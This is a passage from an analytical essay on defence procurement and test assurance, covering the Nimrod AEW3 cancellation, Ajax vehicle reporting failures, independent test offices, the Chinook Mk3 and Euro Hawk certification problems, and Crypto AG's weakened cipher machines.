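In March 1977 Britain chose the Nimrod AEW3 to replace its ageing Shackleton aircraft for airborne early warning. An early warning aircraft carries a radar high enough to detect low-flying attackers that the horizon hides from ground radars, and it directs fighters towards them. British Aerospace supplied the airframes, and GEC Avionics developed the radar and computers. The Royal Air Force (RAF) expected to start training with the aircraft in 1982 and to use it in operations from 1984.

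The airframes met their contract, but the electronics did not work properly. For most of the programme, the ministry paid GEC's costs plus a 4 per cent profit, according to James Prior, GEC's chairman and a Conservative MP. Prior later told Parliament that GEC should have stopped at least five years earlier, but that such a contract tempts a firm to carry on and hope.

In February 1986 the government opened the contest to foreign aircraft. It also agreed to six more months of work on Nimrod, for which GEC and the ministry would each pay £25 million. By the autumn the only remaining rival was Boeing's E-3A, known as AWACS, which the US Air Force and NATO already used.

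The Defence Secretary, George Younger, told MPs on 18 December that he had judged Nimrod against the RAF's 1977 requirement, not against the Boeing. Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament, shows that the ministry had added only in-flight refuelling to that requirement. The choice of standard mattered to GEC as well as the RAF, because a direct comparison could have penalised Nimrod for lacking features that nobody had ordered. A new requirement would probably have been harder to meet, since the threat from Soviet aircraft had grown since 1977.

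Nimrod still fell well short. Its radar's range was too short, and it detected fewer than half of the available targets at any one time. On average, it could follow an aircraft for less than half the time the RAF had specified. If the computer lost a target and then found it again, the crew might think there were two aircraft. By GEC's own figures, the system would reach only 70 per cent of the required reliability even after the planned improvements. Younger also told MPs that only one of 20 test flights had produced satisfactory data, according to The Press' *British M.P.s endorse rejection of Nimrod* (1986).

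GEC accepted that Nimrod did not yet meet the requirement, but said it could fix the problems in about three years. The ministry's experts had watched improvements in one part of the system make other parts worse. They unanimously thought Nimrod was unlikely to meet the requirement before the mid-1990s, if ever. Younger took their advice and cancelled the programme.

Britain had spent or committed £660 million over nine years, about half the expected total according to Hansard's *Project cancellations*, and worth £930 million at 1986–87 prices. Younger was right to leave this money out of his comparison, because neither choice could recover it. Six Boeings would cost £860 million, including the cost of ending the Nimrod contracts, which was £200 million more than finishing 11 Nimrods. Boeing also promised £130 of work for British firms for every £100 Britain spent, and Younger expected this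 to replace at least as many jobs as the cancellation destroyed. The promise made it politically easier to reject Nimrod, though the contract had no penalty if Boeing broke that promise.

By 1991 the government had ordered a seventh Boeing, and that year it put the cost of the Boeings at £990 million (Hansard, 1991). The Shackletons served until July 1991, seven years after Nimrod was due to replace them.

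### The objections in Parliament

Labour forced an emergency debate the same evening. More than 70 MPs, many with GEC factories in their constituencies, had already signed a motion in favour of Nimrod. Labour's defence spokesman, Denzil Davies, said that Britain would be left making parts for other countries' systems. He also reminded Younger of his own statement on television two weeks earlier that both systems worked. Younger replied that Nimrod did work, but nowhere near well enough.

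Prior blamed the ministry for much of the failure. Hansard's *Airborne early warning system* records him saying that the ministry had refused to pay for a more powerful computer and had cut ground tests of the radar transmitter in 1980–81 to save money. If so, GEC had to look in flight for some faults that it could have found more cheaply on the ground. Prior also cited 3,845 modifications since 1979 as evidence that the ministry kept changing how it interpreted the requirement. A junior minister answered that these were ordinary changes during development, and we cannot tell from the total alone who was right.

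On price, Prior argued that GEC had offered to finish all 11 aircraft for a fixed £508 million. The ministry estimated the remaining cost at about £660 million, though that figure may have included work outside GEC's offer. Either way, Nimrod was cheaper only if it would eventually work.

Edward Heath, a former Conservative prime minister, objected that military chiefs were not responsible for jobs, exports or the national budget, so their opinion should not settle the matter. Ministers did have to weigh those things, but jobs and exports could only make Nimrod's faults more tolerable. They could not improve the poor radar picture that RAF crews would have had. Another Conservative, Cecil Parkinson, believed that British engineers would solve the problems if given nine more years, but the RAF needed the aircraft long before then.

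The best objection was that the people who judged the evidence were not independent. Several MPs said that the RAF had always wanted AWACS, and Labour's Doug Hoyle complained that the RAF was acting as both prosecutor and witness. Government scientists at the Boscombe Down test centre had done much of the assessment, but they too belonged to the ministry. Kevin McNamara, also Labour, cited a Guardian report that the ministry's risk assessors had approached outside computer and radar specialists, and that another part of the ministry had told them to stop.

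GEC accepted that Nimrod fell short, so bias in the flight tests is less of a worry. The forecast was more open to dispute, because it depended on whether engineers could fix several connected faults in three years. An outside panel could have examined that question in a few weeks. GEC had offered to pay for more assessment until mid-January, and the first Boeing would not arrive until 1991, so a short wait would have done little harm. The government refused an inquiry and won the vote by 339 to 170.

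### When to relax a standard

AWACS had been in NATO service since 1982, but it helped the ministry reject Nimrod only once ministers were willing to buy it. After they had opened the contest and obtained a price and a delivery date, they took ten months to make a decision they had put off for years. Nimrod's bad results reached the minister much sooner than those of the Ajax armoured vehicle did.

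South Korea also had an alternative in Renk's transmission, which let it reject SNT's in 2018 and 2020 and still get its tanks. But this alternative did not prevent the compromise of 2024. Renk was still selling transmissions, and in October 2023 it signed a contract with Hyundai Rotem for 197 of them, with an option for 800 more, according to Asian Military Review's *South Korea nears fielding of fully domestic K2 MBT powerpack*. However, Renk's transmission no longer met all the buyer's aims, because using it left South Korea subject to German export controls.

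Two programmes are not enough to isolate the effect of having an alternative, especially when their shortfalls were so different. SNT's transmission missed its target by about 4 per cent, while Nimrod could follow aircraft for less than half the required time. Even Younger allowed some flexibility, since he expected the Boeing to "meet or come close to" the 1977 standard. He also said the main gap in one of GEC's interim offers was the lack of a secure data link, although Boeing's link was still in development too. The ministry later said the two firms' plans for the link carried similar risk (Hansard, 1987).

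Relaxing a standard can be reasonable. A transmission that lasts 306 hours is worth almost as much as one that lasts 320, and a government may sensibly accept it in return for more exports and cheaper repairs. But the buyer should know what caused the failure and check that the remedy works. DAPA's case would have been much stronger if SNT had modified the blade and completed another full run. The 2024 test took about four months and the tanks were due by 2028, so there was probably time.

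It also matters whether the buyer grants an exception or changes the definition of failure. DAPA's exception left a public record that the transmission had stopped at 306 hours, so crews and foreign customers can ask about its brakes. If DAPA had redefined the fault as minor, the same run would have counted as a pass. The buyer should also decide before the test which results would lead to rejection. DAPA announced its plan to use the transmission ten months before the test began, which makes it hard to know whether any likely result would have changed its decision.

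SNT's remedy would not work for an AI model. A faulty model can't be replaced with a spare, as a broken transmission can, because every copy has the same faults. To reject the model without losing the capability, a ministry would need a different model ready to replace it.

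## How test results fail to reach the people who decide

George Younger could cancel Nimrod AEW3 because he knew how badly it had done in tests. When soldiers testing the Ajax armoured vehicle complained about vibration in December 2019, however, nobody told the minister responsible for buying it until November 2020.

### How warnings lose force

Test results usually reach a minister through a chain of summaries. Suppose testers find that the drone-footage model misses half of the vehicles under camouflage nets. The project manager expects the developer to fix this, and tells the programme director that performance under camouflage needs more work. The director has dozens of other problems to report, and writes that engineers are dealing with the remaining technical issues. The minister then reads that the programme is on track. Each person could defend what they wrote, but the minister does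 not know that the model misses half the camouflaged vehicles.

The people who write these summaries are often responsible for delivering the product on time. They know the plan for fixing each fault, and they may believe in it because they wrote it. Reporting a serious fault can also look like admitting failure.

Some warnings disappear completely. If a warning has to pass through five people, and each passes it on 80 per cent of the time, it reaches the minister only 33 per cent of the time (0.8^5). This affects what the minister should conclude from hearing nothing. Suppose the minister starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance of a serious fault, and that the testers would find any such fault and never raise a false alarm. After hearing nothing, the minister should put the probability at

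P(fault | silence) = (0.3 × 0.67) / (0.3 × 0.67 + 0.7) ≈ 0.22

If the warning had to pass through only one person, silence would lower the probability to 8 per cent. When it has to pass through many people, a minister learns very little from hearing no bad news.

Warnings fail for different reasons, which need different remedies. Some people conceal a known fault from someone who needs to know about it, and punishment may deter them. Others play down a fault because they sincerely expect to fix it. Punishment does little about this optimism and may make them more reluctant to report problems early. A forecast by outsiders is more useful in these cases. Sometimes testers want to report a fault but have no channel to anyone with the authority to act, so they need a direct route to a senior official.

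### The first warnings about Ajax

General Dynamics UK, a subsidiary of an American company, makes the Ajax armoured vehicle in Merthyr Tydfil, according to Nation.Cymru's *Welsh-built armoured vehicle may never be fit for combat*. It won the contract to develop Ajax in 2010, and in 2014 the Ministry of Defence ordered 589 vehicles in six versions for about £5.5 billion. Adapting an existing foreign design should have reduced the risk, but the ministry set around 1,200 requirements for each version and in effect made it a new vehicle, according to *The Ajax programme* (2022) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor.

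General Dynamics started production before the design was finished. The ministry had expected the two stages to overlap for three years and four months, but the overlap grew to seven years and nine months. By December 2021 the company had built 324 hulls, so any change to the design could mean altering vehicles already built. The ministry had paid £3.2 billion, mostly as the company reached production milestones, and the Army had received 26 vehicles. The ministry came to believe these payments had encouraged the company to put production ahead of quality.

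Dstl, the ministry's laboratory, had warned since 2014 that Ajax might not comply with the law on noise and vibration, but as an adviser it could not make procurement officials respond. By December 2021 it was tracking 136 concerns about the vehicle, and General Dynamics told the National Audit Office that it had not known about them.

In 2022 the Defence Secretary asked a barrister, Clive Sheldon, to find out why information about the Ajax programme had been passed on so poorly. Sheldon (2023), in *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review*, traces much of the pressure to the July 2020 deadline for initial operating capability, which people treated as immovable. When a renegotiation of the contract in 2018 left the programme 15 months behind, its leaders kept the date but reduced the number and capability of the vehicles needed to declare initial operating capability.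 The note to the ministry's investment committee about the renegotiation did not make this change explicit.

The table, based on Sheldon's account, compares what people close to the programme knew with what they or their superiors told the ministry's head office, ministers and MPs.

| Date | Known within the programme | Reported higher up |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2019 | The Army's programme director puts the chance of meeting the July 2020 date at 30 per cent, then 10 per cent | The date is "challenging" but "achievable" |
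| May 2020 | The project team sees a "litany" of technical issues | Ajax is on course for full capability by 2025 |
| August to September 2020 | Early measurements suggest that crews could exceed exposure limits within minutes | There has been a "breakthrough" on technical and safety issues |
| October to November 2020 | Noise tests limit some vehicles to as little as five minutes' use | The Army is on "the cusp" of receiving the fleet |

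The injury reports followed a similar course. The commander of the Army's trials unit raised his crews' complaints with officials and officers in several organisations, but as a lieutenant colonel he thought it would be wrong to go outside his chain of command to reach their superiors. The procurement team's leader waited for firm measurements because the reports of harm were anecdotal and General Dynamics said its own crews had suffered no ill effects. A senior Army officer remembered hearing that crews had "tingly feet" for up to an hour after driving, but understood that others were dealing with it.

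Concerns also failed to get through by other routes. Procurement officials discouraged Dstl from taking its technical concerns directly to the Army's safety team. In May 2020 the ministry's land safety regulator put the safety team's concerns into a report, then withdrew it the next day. That summer the Army and the procurement body signed documents clearing Ajax for training, even though the trials team had begun to report injuries. In November the official in charge of the programme banned soldiers from driving it. Trials resumed in March 2021 and stopped again in June, after further vibration tests.

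Sheldon saw no evidence of misconduct. He mostly describes optimism and missing channels of communication. He concluded that the officials and officers who gave evidence to MPs in October 2020 had said nothing factually incorrect, but had left Parliament with too favourable an impression. The BBC's *Systemic failures found in MoD Ajax vehicle review* reports that when the government published his review, the procurement minister, James Cartlidge, emphasised that Sheldon had not found that ministers or Parliament were misled. That was a fair account of people's motives, but Parliament had still been badly informed.

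### The readiness declaration of November 2025

By January 2023 the ministry believed it had a workable solution to the noise and vibration. Westminster Brief records that an MP gave 23 July 2025 as the date when General Dynamics met its criteria for initial operating capability. The Army approved the declaration of that capability on 15 September, and Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, approved it on 5 November, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 14th January 2026* (2026).

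Pollard knew about the programme's past and took the unusual step of asking for written confirmation first. The head of the Army and the National Armaments Director told him that "objectively gathered evidence shows Ajax is demonstrably safe to operate", according to Forces News' *Head of the Army told me Ajax was safe to operate*. It was sensible to seek explicit assurance rather than rely on the absence of reported problems. But he asked people at the top of the reporting chain, including the official in charge of the programme, and they could only pass on what had reached them.

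Later that month the Army took 61 vehicles of the Ajax family to Salisbury Plain for Exercise Titan Storm. It stopped the exercise on 22 November because soldiers reported symptoms suggesting noise and vibration injuries. The UK Defence Journal reported that the affected crews had been in 23 of the vehicles. Early counts of the soldiers varied. The following January, Pollard gave a figure of 35 but said two had unrelated symptoms, which leaves the 33 given in later reports. None went to hospital. Pollard had already halted all use of the vehicle in December, after another soldier reported symptoms during a trial.

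On 22 January 2026 Pollard told Parliament that the official in charge was no longer in the role, and he withdrew the declaration of readiness. *'Angry is an understatement'* (Markson, 2026) reports that a review found the advice to ministers had been accurate in calling Ajax safe to operate, but had not given them the full extent of the known risks, particularly from past vibration injuries. Pollard said that people had raised problems but that others had not passed them high enough.

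He had also asked a narrow question. A vehicle can be safe, meaning its noise and vibration stay within legal limits when it is in good order, and still be so unreliable that it is rarely in that condition. A better question would have been what the testers and crews thought was still wrong with the vehicle.

### The Simcock review

In 2026 the ministry appointed Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the government's major projects authority, to examine the events before the declaration. It published his report, *The Second Armoured Cavalry Programme Lessons Learnt Review*, on 30 November. *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Simcock's conclusion that the vehicle's quality in November 2025 was "well short" of what operations would have required. Faults in design and construction made it unreliable and hard to operate and maintain. *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax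 budget after safety review* (Fox and Lion, 2026) reports that Simcock criticised optimism, poor communication and a failure to listen, but found no evidence that leaders had knowingly concealed safety concerns from ministers. The commander of the Army's land forces accepted that "we did not listen well enough".

Many of the failings were ones Sheldon had described three years earlier, although the programme's leaders had all changed. Simcock took this as a sign that the causes lay in the ministry's culture and systems rather than in a few people's decisions. The government had accepted 15 of Sheldon's 24 recommendations in full and the other nine in principle. Sheldon had noticed that the ministry rarely checked whether anyone had carried out the recommendations of earlier reviews.

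Both men had the benefit of hindsight, as Simcock acknowledged, and knew which warnings had turned out to matter. Only four of Dstl's 136 concerns in 2021 were about noise and vibration. A minister given the whole list would not have known to pick out those four, so sending every concern upwards would have helped less than it seems. Ministers also need somebody who understands the evidence well enough to rank the concerns and who gains nothing from an early declaration.

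### How bad is the vehicle?

Later investigations criticised Ajax less than the reviews had criticised its managers. The Army's safety investigators found that noise and vibration had been below the legal limits, and that the soldiers' symptoms had no single cause. The minister's statement, *Tuesday 28th April 2026* (Pollard, 2026), listed wrongly tensioned tracks, loose or missing bolts on engine decks, cold, poor air inside the vehicles, and differences in training. By then, all the soldiers had returned to normal duties. The Ministry of Defence's *The Armoured Cavalry Programme* (2026) reports that a panel of 51 experts from defence, science, medicine and industry agreed that Ajax was safe when crews operated and maintained it within the correct parameters. The panel also made 41 recommendations.

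These findings make it unlikely that Ajax inevitably harms its crews, but they don't establish that it is fit for war, because soldiers may be unable to do the maintenance that keeps it safe. The ministry now expects crews to do maintenance checks every time they stop. Forces News reported that the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee called this unreasonable and complained that the ministry had not clearly explained how Titan Storm had exceeded the vehicle's limits. If loose bolts and slack tracks can make a crew ill after a week on Salisbury Plain, an operational test should measure how quickly the bolts come loose and whether tired soldiers notice.

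General Dynamics has long disputed that the vehicle was to blame. It told auditors in 2022 that noise levels were higher with the Army's headsets than with the ear defenders the company's crews wore, and the Army had known of problems with those headsets since at least 2019. Sheldon made no finding on the cause. If the headsets caused part of the problem, soldiers were still exposed to the noise, but replacing headsets would cost far less than redesigning the vehicle.

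Despite the headlines, the recent increase in Ajax's budget may include little cost overrun. When the ministry published Simcock's report, it raised the programme's budget by £2.2 billion to £8.5 billion, or about £14.4 million per vehicle. The budget had been £6.3 billion since 2014, as a minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Ajax Armoured Vehicle Debate* (2025). *British Army's Ajax cost now exceeds £14m per vehicle* (Thomas, 2026) ranks Ajax as the second most expensive vehicle of its type in Europe. But Pollard said that most of the increase was for maintaining and operating the fleet, which the ministry had always planned to pay for. That is plausible, because in 2022 the ministry already estimated the cost over the vehicle's whole life at more than £10 billion.

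Some of the new money pays for improvements, including an automatic track tensioner and better crew comfort. In April Pollard had said that the existing budget would cover an earlier set of improvements to air filtration, heating and electrical power. The ministry has not made clear how much of the new money will go on correcting faults.

### How much did domestic production matter?

Some of Ajax's worst problems date from before much of the work came to Wales. The ministry set the requirements and signed the production contract by 2014. General Dynamics announced in 2015 that it would assemble most of the vehicles in Merthyr Tydfil. Its main rival for the original contract, BAE Systems, had offered a Swedish design and also promised British jobs. The ministry would probably have written an equally long list of requirements for that vehicle, and its trial results would have gone through the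 same officials.

Sheldon attributes the reporting failures to the fixed date, overwork, rank and unclear responsibilities. He does not blame a wish to protect Welsh jobs. This is weak evidence that jobs had no influence, because his terms of reference excluded the question of whether the ministry had bought the right vehicle. By 2021 the jobs and the billions already committed gave ministers strong reasons to continue the programme. Ministers would have faced some of the same pressure with an imported vehicle if the ministry had paid as much before testing it.

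A longer history of domestic production may matter more. *Lessons from the Ajax Programme*, a 2022 paper from the London defence institute RUSI, places Ajax after more than 15 years in which Britain started armoured vehicle projects and failed to follow them through, so industry and government both lost expertise. A ministry without its own experts has to rely on companies' estimates of how long a design will take and what it will cost. RUSI concludes that a government that wants to keep a national industry must give it steady orders.

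That supports domestic production if the state can afford the orders. It also suggests that occasional domestic projects are a poor bargain, because the buyer pays extra for local work without keeping the skills. But even if the government imported every vehicle, it could retain its own engineers and testers, whom it needs to judge a supplier's claims.

Ajax complicates the view that domestic systems are easier to assure. British soldiers drove the vehicles, military scientists measured them, and a government laboratory spent years examining the design. The ministry had enough access to find the problem. By the summer of 2020 several of its organisations knew about the complaints, but the minister did not.

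### Britain's Military Aviation Authority

Britain had already tried to fix this problem for aircraft. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It was a maritime patrol version of the aircraft that Younger had rejected for early warning. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

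Haddon-Cave concentrated on the Nimrod's safety case, the document setting out the argument and evidence that the aircraft was acceptably safe. BAE Systems had drawn it up only a few years before the accident. The company left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified, and Haddon-Cave concluded that it had deliberately not disclosed the scale of this when it handed over the work. Neither Sheldon nor Simcock found such concealment in the Ajax programme. Optimism made the Nimrod concealment easier, because nearly everyone assumed that an aircraft with over 30 years of service must be safe. QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, approved the work without properly checking it.

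Being a separate company did not make QinetiQ an effective check. Haddon-Cave wanted a regulator with its own authority, separate from the people who bought and flew the aircraft. The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. It writes the safety rules for military flying, certifies aircraft types and audits the organisations that design, maintain and operate them. Its staff work for the ministry, so they are independent of individual programmes but not of the ministry itself.

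The aviation reforms also made named commanders, called duty holders, personally responsible for risks to life. The ministry later used the same system on land, including for Ajax. The commander of the trials unit was a duty holder, and his formal way to escalate a risk was to tell the duty holder above him that he could no longer control it. He did not do this until June 2021 because he had accepted, with growing doubts, that limits on the vehicle's use were enough. Meanwhile, a more senior officer was reassured by the silence, assuming that a duty holder would have spoken up if the trials were unsafe.

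Ajax also had a safety regulator, but the regulator withdrew its report after a day. The power to refuse a certificate is more useful than a report, because the programme then has to produce evidence before it can proceed. Certification can be slow. Watchkeeper, a British Army drone that a French-owned firm developed in Britain from an Israeli design, entered service about four years late, partly because it was hard to certify. Some of that delay was probably justified, because the drone flies over towns.

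In his April statement Pollard borrowed another idea from aviation. Different people in the Army's chain of command will be responsible for operating Ajax and for maintaining it, so that a commander who wants to use a vehicle cannot overrule the person who says it needs repair. This directly addresses the loose bolts but helps less with a design fault, which maintenance cannot remove.

### The American operational test office

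The US Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has a broader task than an aviation regulator, since the office also examines whether weapons work in combat conditions. The president appoints the director, and the Senate confirms the choice. The director approves test plans for major programmes and reports to the Defense Secretary and Congress, but is not responsible for delivering the weapons. By law, a major weapon cannot normally go into full production until the director reports whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for its users.

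Because Congress also receives the report, the Pentagon cannot easily soften a bad result. An early case was the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that the American company Ford Aerospace built for the US Army. The director's office oversaw operational tests in 1985 and judged that the gun did not protect troops adequately. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it that August, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion. The programme was entirely domestic, and its cancellation left the Army without the weapon it had wanted.

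However, the director cannot cancel a program, and the law allows limited production before the tests end. Manufacturers delivered more than 900 F-35 fighters before the Pentagon approved full production in March 2024. By then many air forces were flying the aircraft, and a bad test report could no longer have stopped the program. The director's office could still tell Congress and the crews what was wrong, but it would have had more influence if fewer aircraft had been built before the tests finished.

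In May 2025 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. Salaries can account for only a small part of that, since the 48 jobs cut would each have to cost over $6 million a year to produce the whole saving. Most of it would have to come from elsewhere, such as spending on the outside analysts who help the office plan tests and interpret the data.

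The director's staff give Congress a second reading of data from the Army, Navy and Air Force, whose own operational testers run most of the trials. Those testers belong to organisations that usually want the weapon, as the RAF wanted AWACS, and their reports pass through commanders who have promised to deliver it. The case for the cuts is that a second group in the Pentagon can duplicate the services' work and slow urgent programmes down. If the director's remaining staff cover as many programmes as before, each of them now has about twice as many.

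Hegseth's order could not change the duties Congress had written into law. The office's staffing may have changed since then. The effect on weapons will be hard to measure, because if the office reports fewer faults over the next few years, Congress will not know whether the weapons have improved or the remaining staff have had less time to look for them.

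## What a buyer can inspect in a domestic system and in an imported one

Even a fully staffed test office depends on what the supplier lets it examine. Test flights show how an aircraft handles, but they tell a regulator little about faults that are rare and deadly. Imagine a rule that a helicopter's flight displays may dangerously mislead the pilot no more than once in 10 million flying hours. If such failures occur at a constant rate λ, testers who want 95 per cent confidence need a failure-free run of

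n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

which here is about 30 million hours. Eight helicopters flying 500 hours a year each would take 7,500 years.

Regulators therefore look inside the product. They read design records to learn which hazards the engineers considered. They can analyse source code, the instructions that programmers write, to work out what the software will do in conditions no test pilot has met. They also need to question the engineers, because records are never complete. A foreign supplier may withhold all three, either to protect trade secrets or because its government forbids the export. A domestic supplier has trade secrets too, but it needs no export licence to show its work to its own government, and it usually depends more on the ministry's next order.

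### The Chinook Mk3

In July 1995 Britain's Ministry of Defence decided that eight of the 14 Chinook helicopters it was buying from Boeing should have longer range, night-vision sensors and better navigation, mainly for special forces. The eight were to cost £259 million and start arriving by November 1998. The National Audit Office's *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004) reports that the new displays did not fit the existing cockpit. A fully digital cockpit, like the one in Dutch Chinooks, would have exceeded the budget, so the ministry chose a mixture of old instruments and new screens that no other Chinook had.

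The ministry had accepted all eight helicopters by December 2001. They met the contract, and in some respects exceeded it, but the RAF could not use them. The cockpit relied on software, but the contract did not require anyone to analyse the code and its documentation against British standards. The ministry had expected to rely on the cockpit's similarity to the Dutch design, which was the source of the new displays, but that argument failed because the British cockpit combined the parts in a new way. Pilots could fly the helicopters only above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and where they could see well enough to manage without the displays, so the helicopters were suitable only for limited trials.

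The contract had other gaps. The helicopters had only 55 of the 100 features that the ministry called essential, and 23 of those 55, such as room for troops, came with any Chinook. Some features were left out because the technology was immature, but the ministry could find no record of why it had left out most of the missing ones.

MPs concentrated on the source code. Edward Leigh, chairman of the Public Accounts Committee, which published *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009), called the failure to secure access to it "appalling". According to Army Technology, Boeing refused to provide the code when the ministry eventually asked for it. However, the code might not have been enough to certify the aircraft. By 2004 one of the main avionics contractors had offered some of its software data, but the National Audit Office warned that the old software did not suit the techniques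 for confirming that a design is robust. Programmers have to write software with this kind of analysis in mind, so a buyer who asks for the code after delivery may get it and still be unable to certify the aircraft.

The ministry then spent about five years choosing and negotiating a repair programme called Fix to Field. In March 2007 it dropped the programme because it needed more helicopters in Afghanistan quickly, and decided to convert the eight to roughly the standard of its ordinary Chinooks. It did not consult Boeing first, and the estimated cost of the conversion later rose by 70 per cent. The ministry defended this in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Fourth to the Sixth* by saying that asking Boeing would have cast doubt on Fix to Field before ministers had made a decision.

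In 2008 the National Audit Office put the total cost at about £422 million, 63 per cent more than the original £259 million, although the higher figure included some night-flying equipment for other Chinooks. According to FlightGlobal, the auditors thought Fix to Field would have cost £85 million more but was "well planned, technically mature, and affordable". The first converted helicopter flew in July 2009, more than seven years after delivery. The Public Accounts Committee concluded that the shortage had forced British troops in Afghanistan to make more journeys on dangerous roads.

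### Importing, modification or a weak contract?

The other six helicopters in the order were plainer Chinooks, known as Mk2a, and they flew satisfactorily from delivery. They had the same manufacturer and buyer as the Mk3s, so importing alone did not keep the Mk3s in storage. The Mk3 had a unique cockpit, and the contract did not secure the evidence needed to assure that cockpit. The ministry solved the problem without changing supplier, by removing much of what made the eight Mk3s different.

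The effects of the modification and the contract are harder to separate, because the same eight helicopters had both, and each probably made the other worse. A buyer who accepts a standard cockpit needs fewer promises from the supplier, because earlier customers have already produced much of the evidence. A buyer who wants something unique has to pay for new evidence and should require it in the contract.

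Importing probably made the mistake harder to correct. A British manufacturer could also have said that the contract didn't oblige it to hand over its code, but it would have had more future business to lose. The ministry could have got much of the same protection by negotiating access to the code in 1995, when it could still have bought elsewhere, so this isn't a general case for building helicopters at home.

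The ministry later adopted this approach, telling MPs that it would sign no contract until it had arranged access to essential source code or found another way to assure safety. It would count a refusal to give access against a bidder and consider any restrictions a foreign government might add, according to HM Treasury. Britain has since ordered 14 more Chinooks, due from 2027. Boeing certifies the basic design, and the aircraft then go through Britain's military airworthiness process, according to the Ministry of Defence (2022). The UK Defence Journal's *Progress on Chinook Extended Range certification* reports that this process takes considerable resources, even for such a familiar helicopter.

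### Euro Hawk

Germany's Euro Hawk drone also combined an American aircraft with national equipment. Northrop Grumman supplied the airframe, a version of its high-altitude Global Hawk, and the European company EADS developed ISIS, a German sensor system for intercepting radio and radar signals. According to a Bundestag document, the government signed a contract in January 2007 with Euro Hawk GmbH, which the two companies had set up for the project. AINonline's *Germany Cancels Euro Hawk UAV Order* (2013) reports that the government planned to spend €1.2 billion.

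The Euro Hawk prototype flew, but in May 2013 Defence Minister Thomas de Maizière cancelled the programme because the ministry could not get the drones certified for ordinary European airspace at an acceptable cost. By then Germany had spent €668 million, according to federal auditors cited in DW's *Auditor slams Euro Hawk project* (2013).

Much of the problem was missing evidence. According to DW's *Botched project*, the ministry seems to have concluded that the American data were insufficient for certification and that tests to recreate them would cost hundreds of millions of euros. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) reported that Northrop Grumman was not prepared to provide certain technical documents. In *SPATZ* (2013), Joachim Spatz, a member of the parliamentary inquiry, said that the American partners could not produce some of the documents and that American rules prevented them from sending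 others. Spatz belonged to a party in the governing coalition, so he had a motive to defend the minister, but his distinction is useful. Domestic production removes foreign restrictions on existing documents, but the buyer would still lack any safety analysis that nobody ever did. The US Air Force had accepted the Global Hawk under its own rules, and the manufacturer may never have needed some of the evidence that Germany wanted.

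The drone also lacked an automatic collision-avoidance system, according to OSW's *The end of the Euro Hawk programme*, a Polish analysis. More documentation would not have fixed that. Britain had similar trouble with its home-developed Watchkeeper, so some of the difficulty came from putting large drones into airspace designed for piloted aircraft.

The manufacturers rejected much of this account. EuroHawk GmbH said that the system had performed flawlessly in its test flights and that reports of excessive certification costs were wrong. Carnegie cited experts who expected the extra equipment alone to cost €600 million, but Aviation Week's *German Euro Hawk Probe Highlights Differing Cost Estimates* describes Northrop Grumman and the minister as still disagreeing widely about the cost of certification. The cost was hard to settle because, without the missing papers, nobody could be sure how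 many tests Germany would have to repeat.

American export law also restricted who could check the evidence, because only organisations named in the project's export agreement could hold the controlled documents. The defence ministry had to obtain one-off permission from the US State Department before Germany's auditors and parliament could see them, according to the Bundestag's *Weitere Verwendung der HALE-Drohne Euro Hawk* (2014), which contains the government's answers to MPs. Because the auditors needed a foreign government's consent to read the files, they could not be fully independent of the supplier's side.

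The auditors nevertheless put much of the blame on the German ministry. According to DefenceTalk's *German Auditor Criticizes Euro Hawk Drone Project Failings* (2013), Angelika Bauch told the inquiry that there had been "no proper expert oversight" and that the ministry should have considered cancelling the project as early as 2009. The first documents to mention the certification problem dated from around 2004. In 2010 officials postponed certification of the planned fleet and settled for checks on the prototype. Spatz says the officials had relied on industry's word and badly underestimated the risk.

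De Maizière argued that continuing had allowed Germany to test the sensor in flight. Pocock reports in *German Defense Minister Says Euro Hawk Termination Partly Due to US Export* that the sensor accounted for €360 million of the €662 million committed to the programme. De Maizière's argument is a reasonable defence of the last few months of flying, since Germany could put the sensor on another aircraft, but a weaker defence of the years when officials knew about the certification problem and did not resolve it.

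Germany had little chance of getting its money back. The ministry's lawyers advised against suing because Germany would have to prove its case, Euro Hawk GmbH was liable only up to the value of its own assets, and the government had no claim on the company's parents. A supplier's promise to provide certification documents protects the buyer much less when the supplier has little to lose by breaking it.

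### Crypto AG

Unlike the German officials, who knew that they lacked documents, governments that bought cipher machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG often did not know that the encryption had been weakened. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company and arranged for it to sell many countries weakened machines, so that American and German codebreakers could read the messages. More than 120 governments bought Crypto's equipment over the decades. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained the owner until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published the full story in February 2020, using internal histories from the two agencies.

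A buyer could easily check that two machines could decrypt each other's messages, that the wrong key produced nonsense, and that the encrypted text looked random, but a weakened machine can pass all three tests. In a simplified example, a machine appears to offer an enormous number of keys but converts each one into one of only 2^40 internal settings, about 1.1 trillion. A modern computer that tries a billion settings a second would get through them all in 18 minutes. But if the buyer encrypted the same message with 10,000 different keys, the chance that any two results matched would be only about 1 in 22,000. To detect the weakness, the buyer would have to run a far larger test and know what to look for.

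A good cryptographer with the complete design would have had a much better chance of finding the weaknesses. The agencies understood this, and wanted weaknesses that the usual statistical tests would miss and that would look like honest mistakes if anyone found them. Some of Crypto's engineers became suspicious. In 1977 the company dismissed one of them, Peter Frutiger, after he apparently fixed weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. Another, Mengia Caflisch, later designed an algorithm so strong that managers stopped production after about 50 machines. Both had the access and skill to find the problem, but they worked for the supplier, and its customers never received a proper warning.

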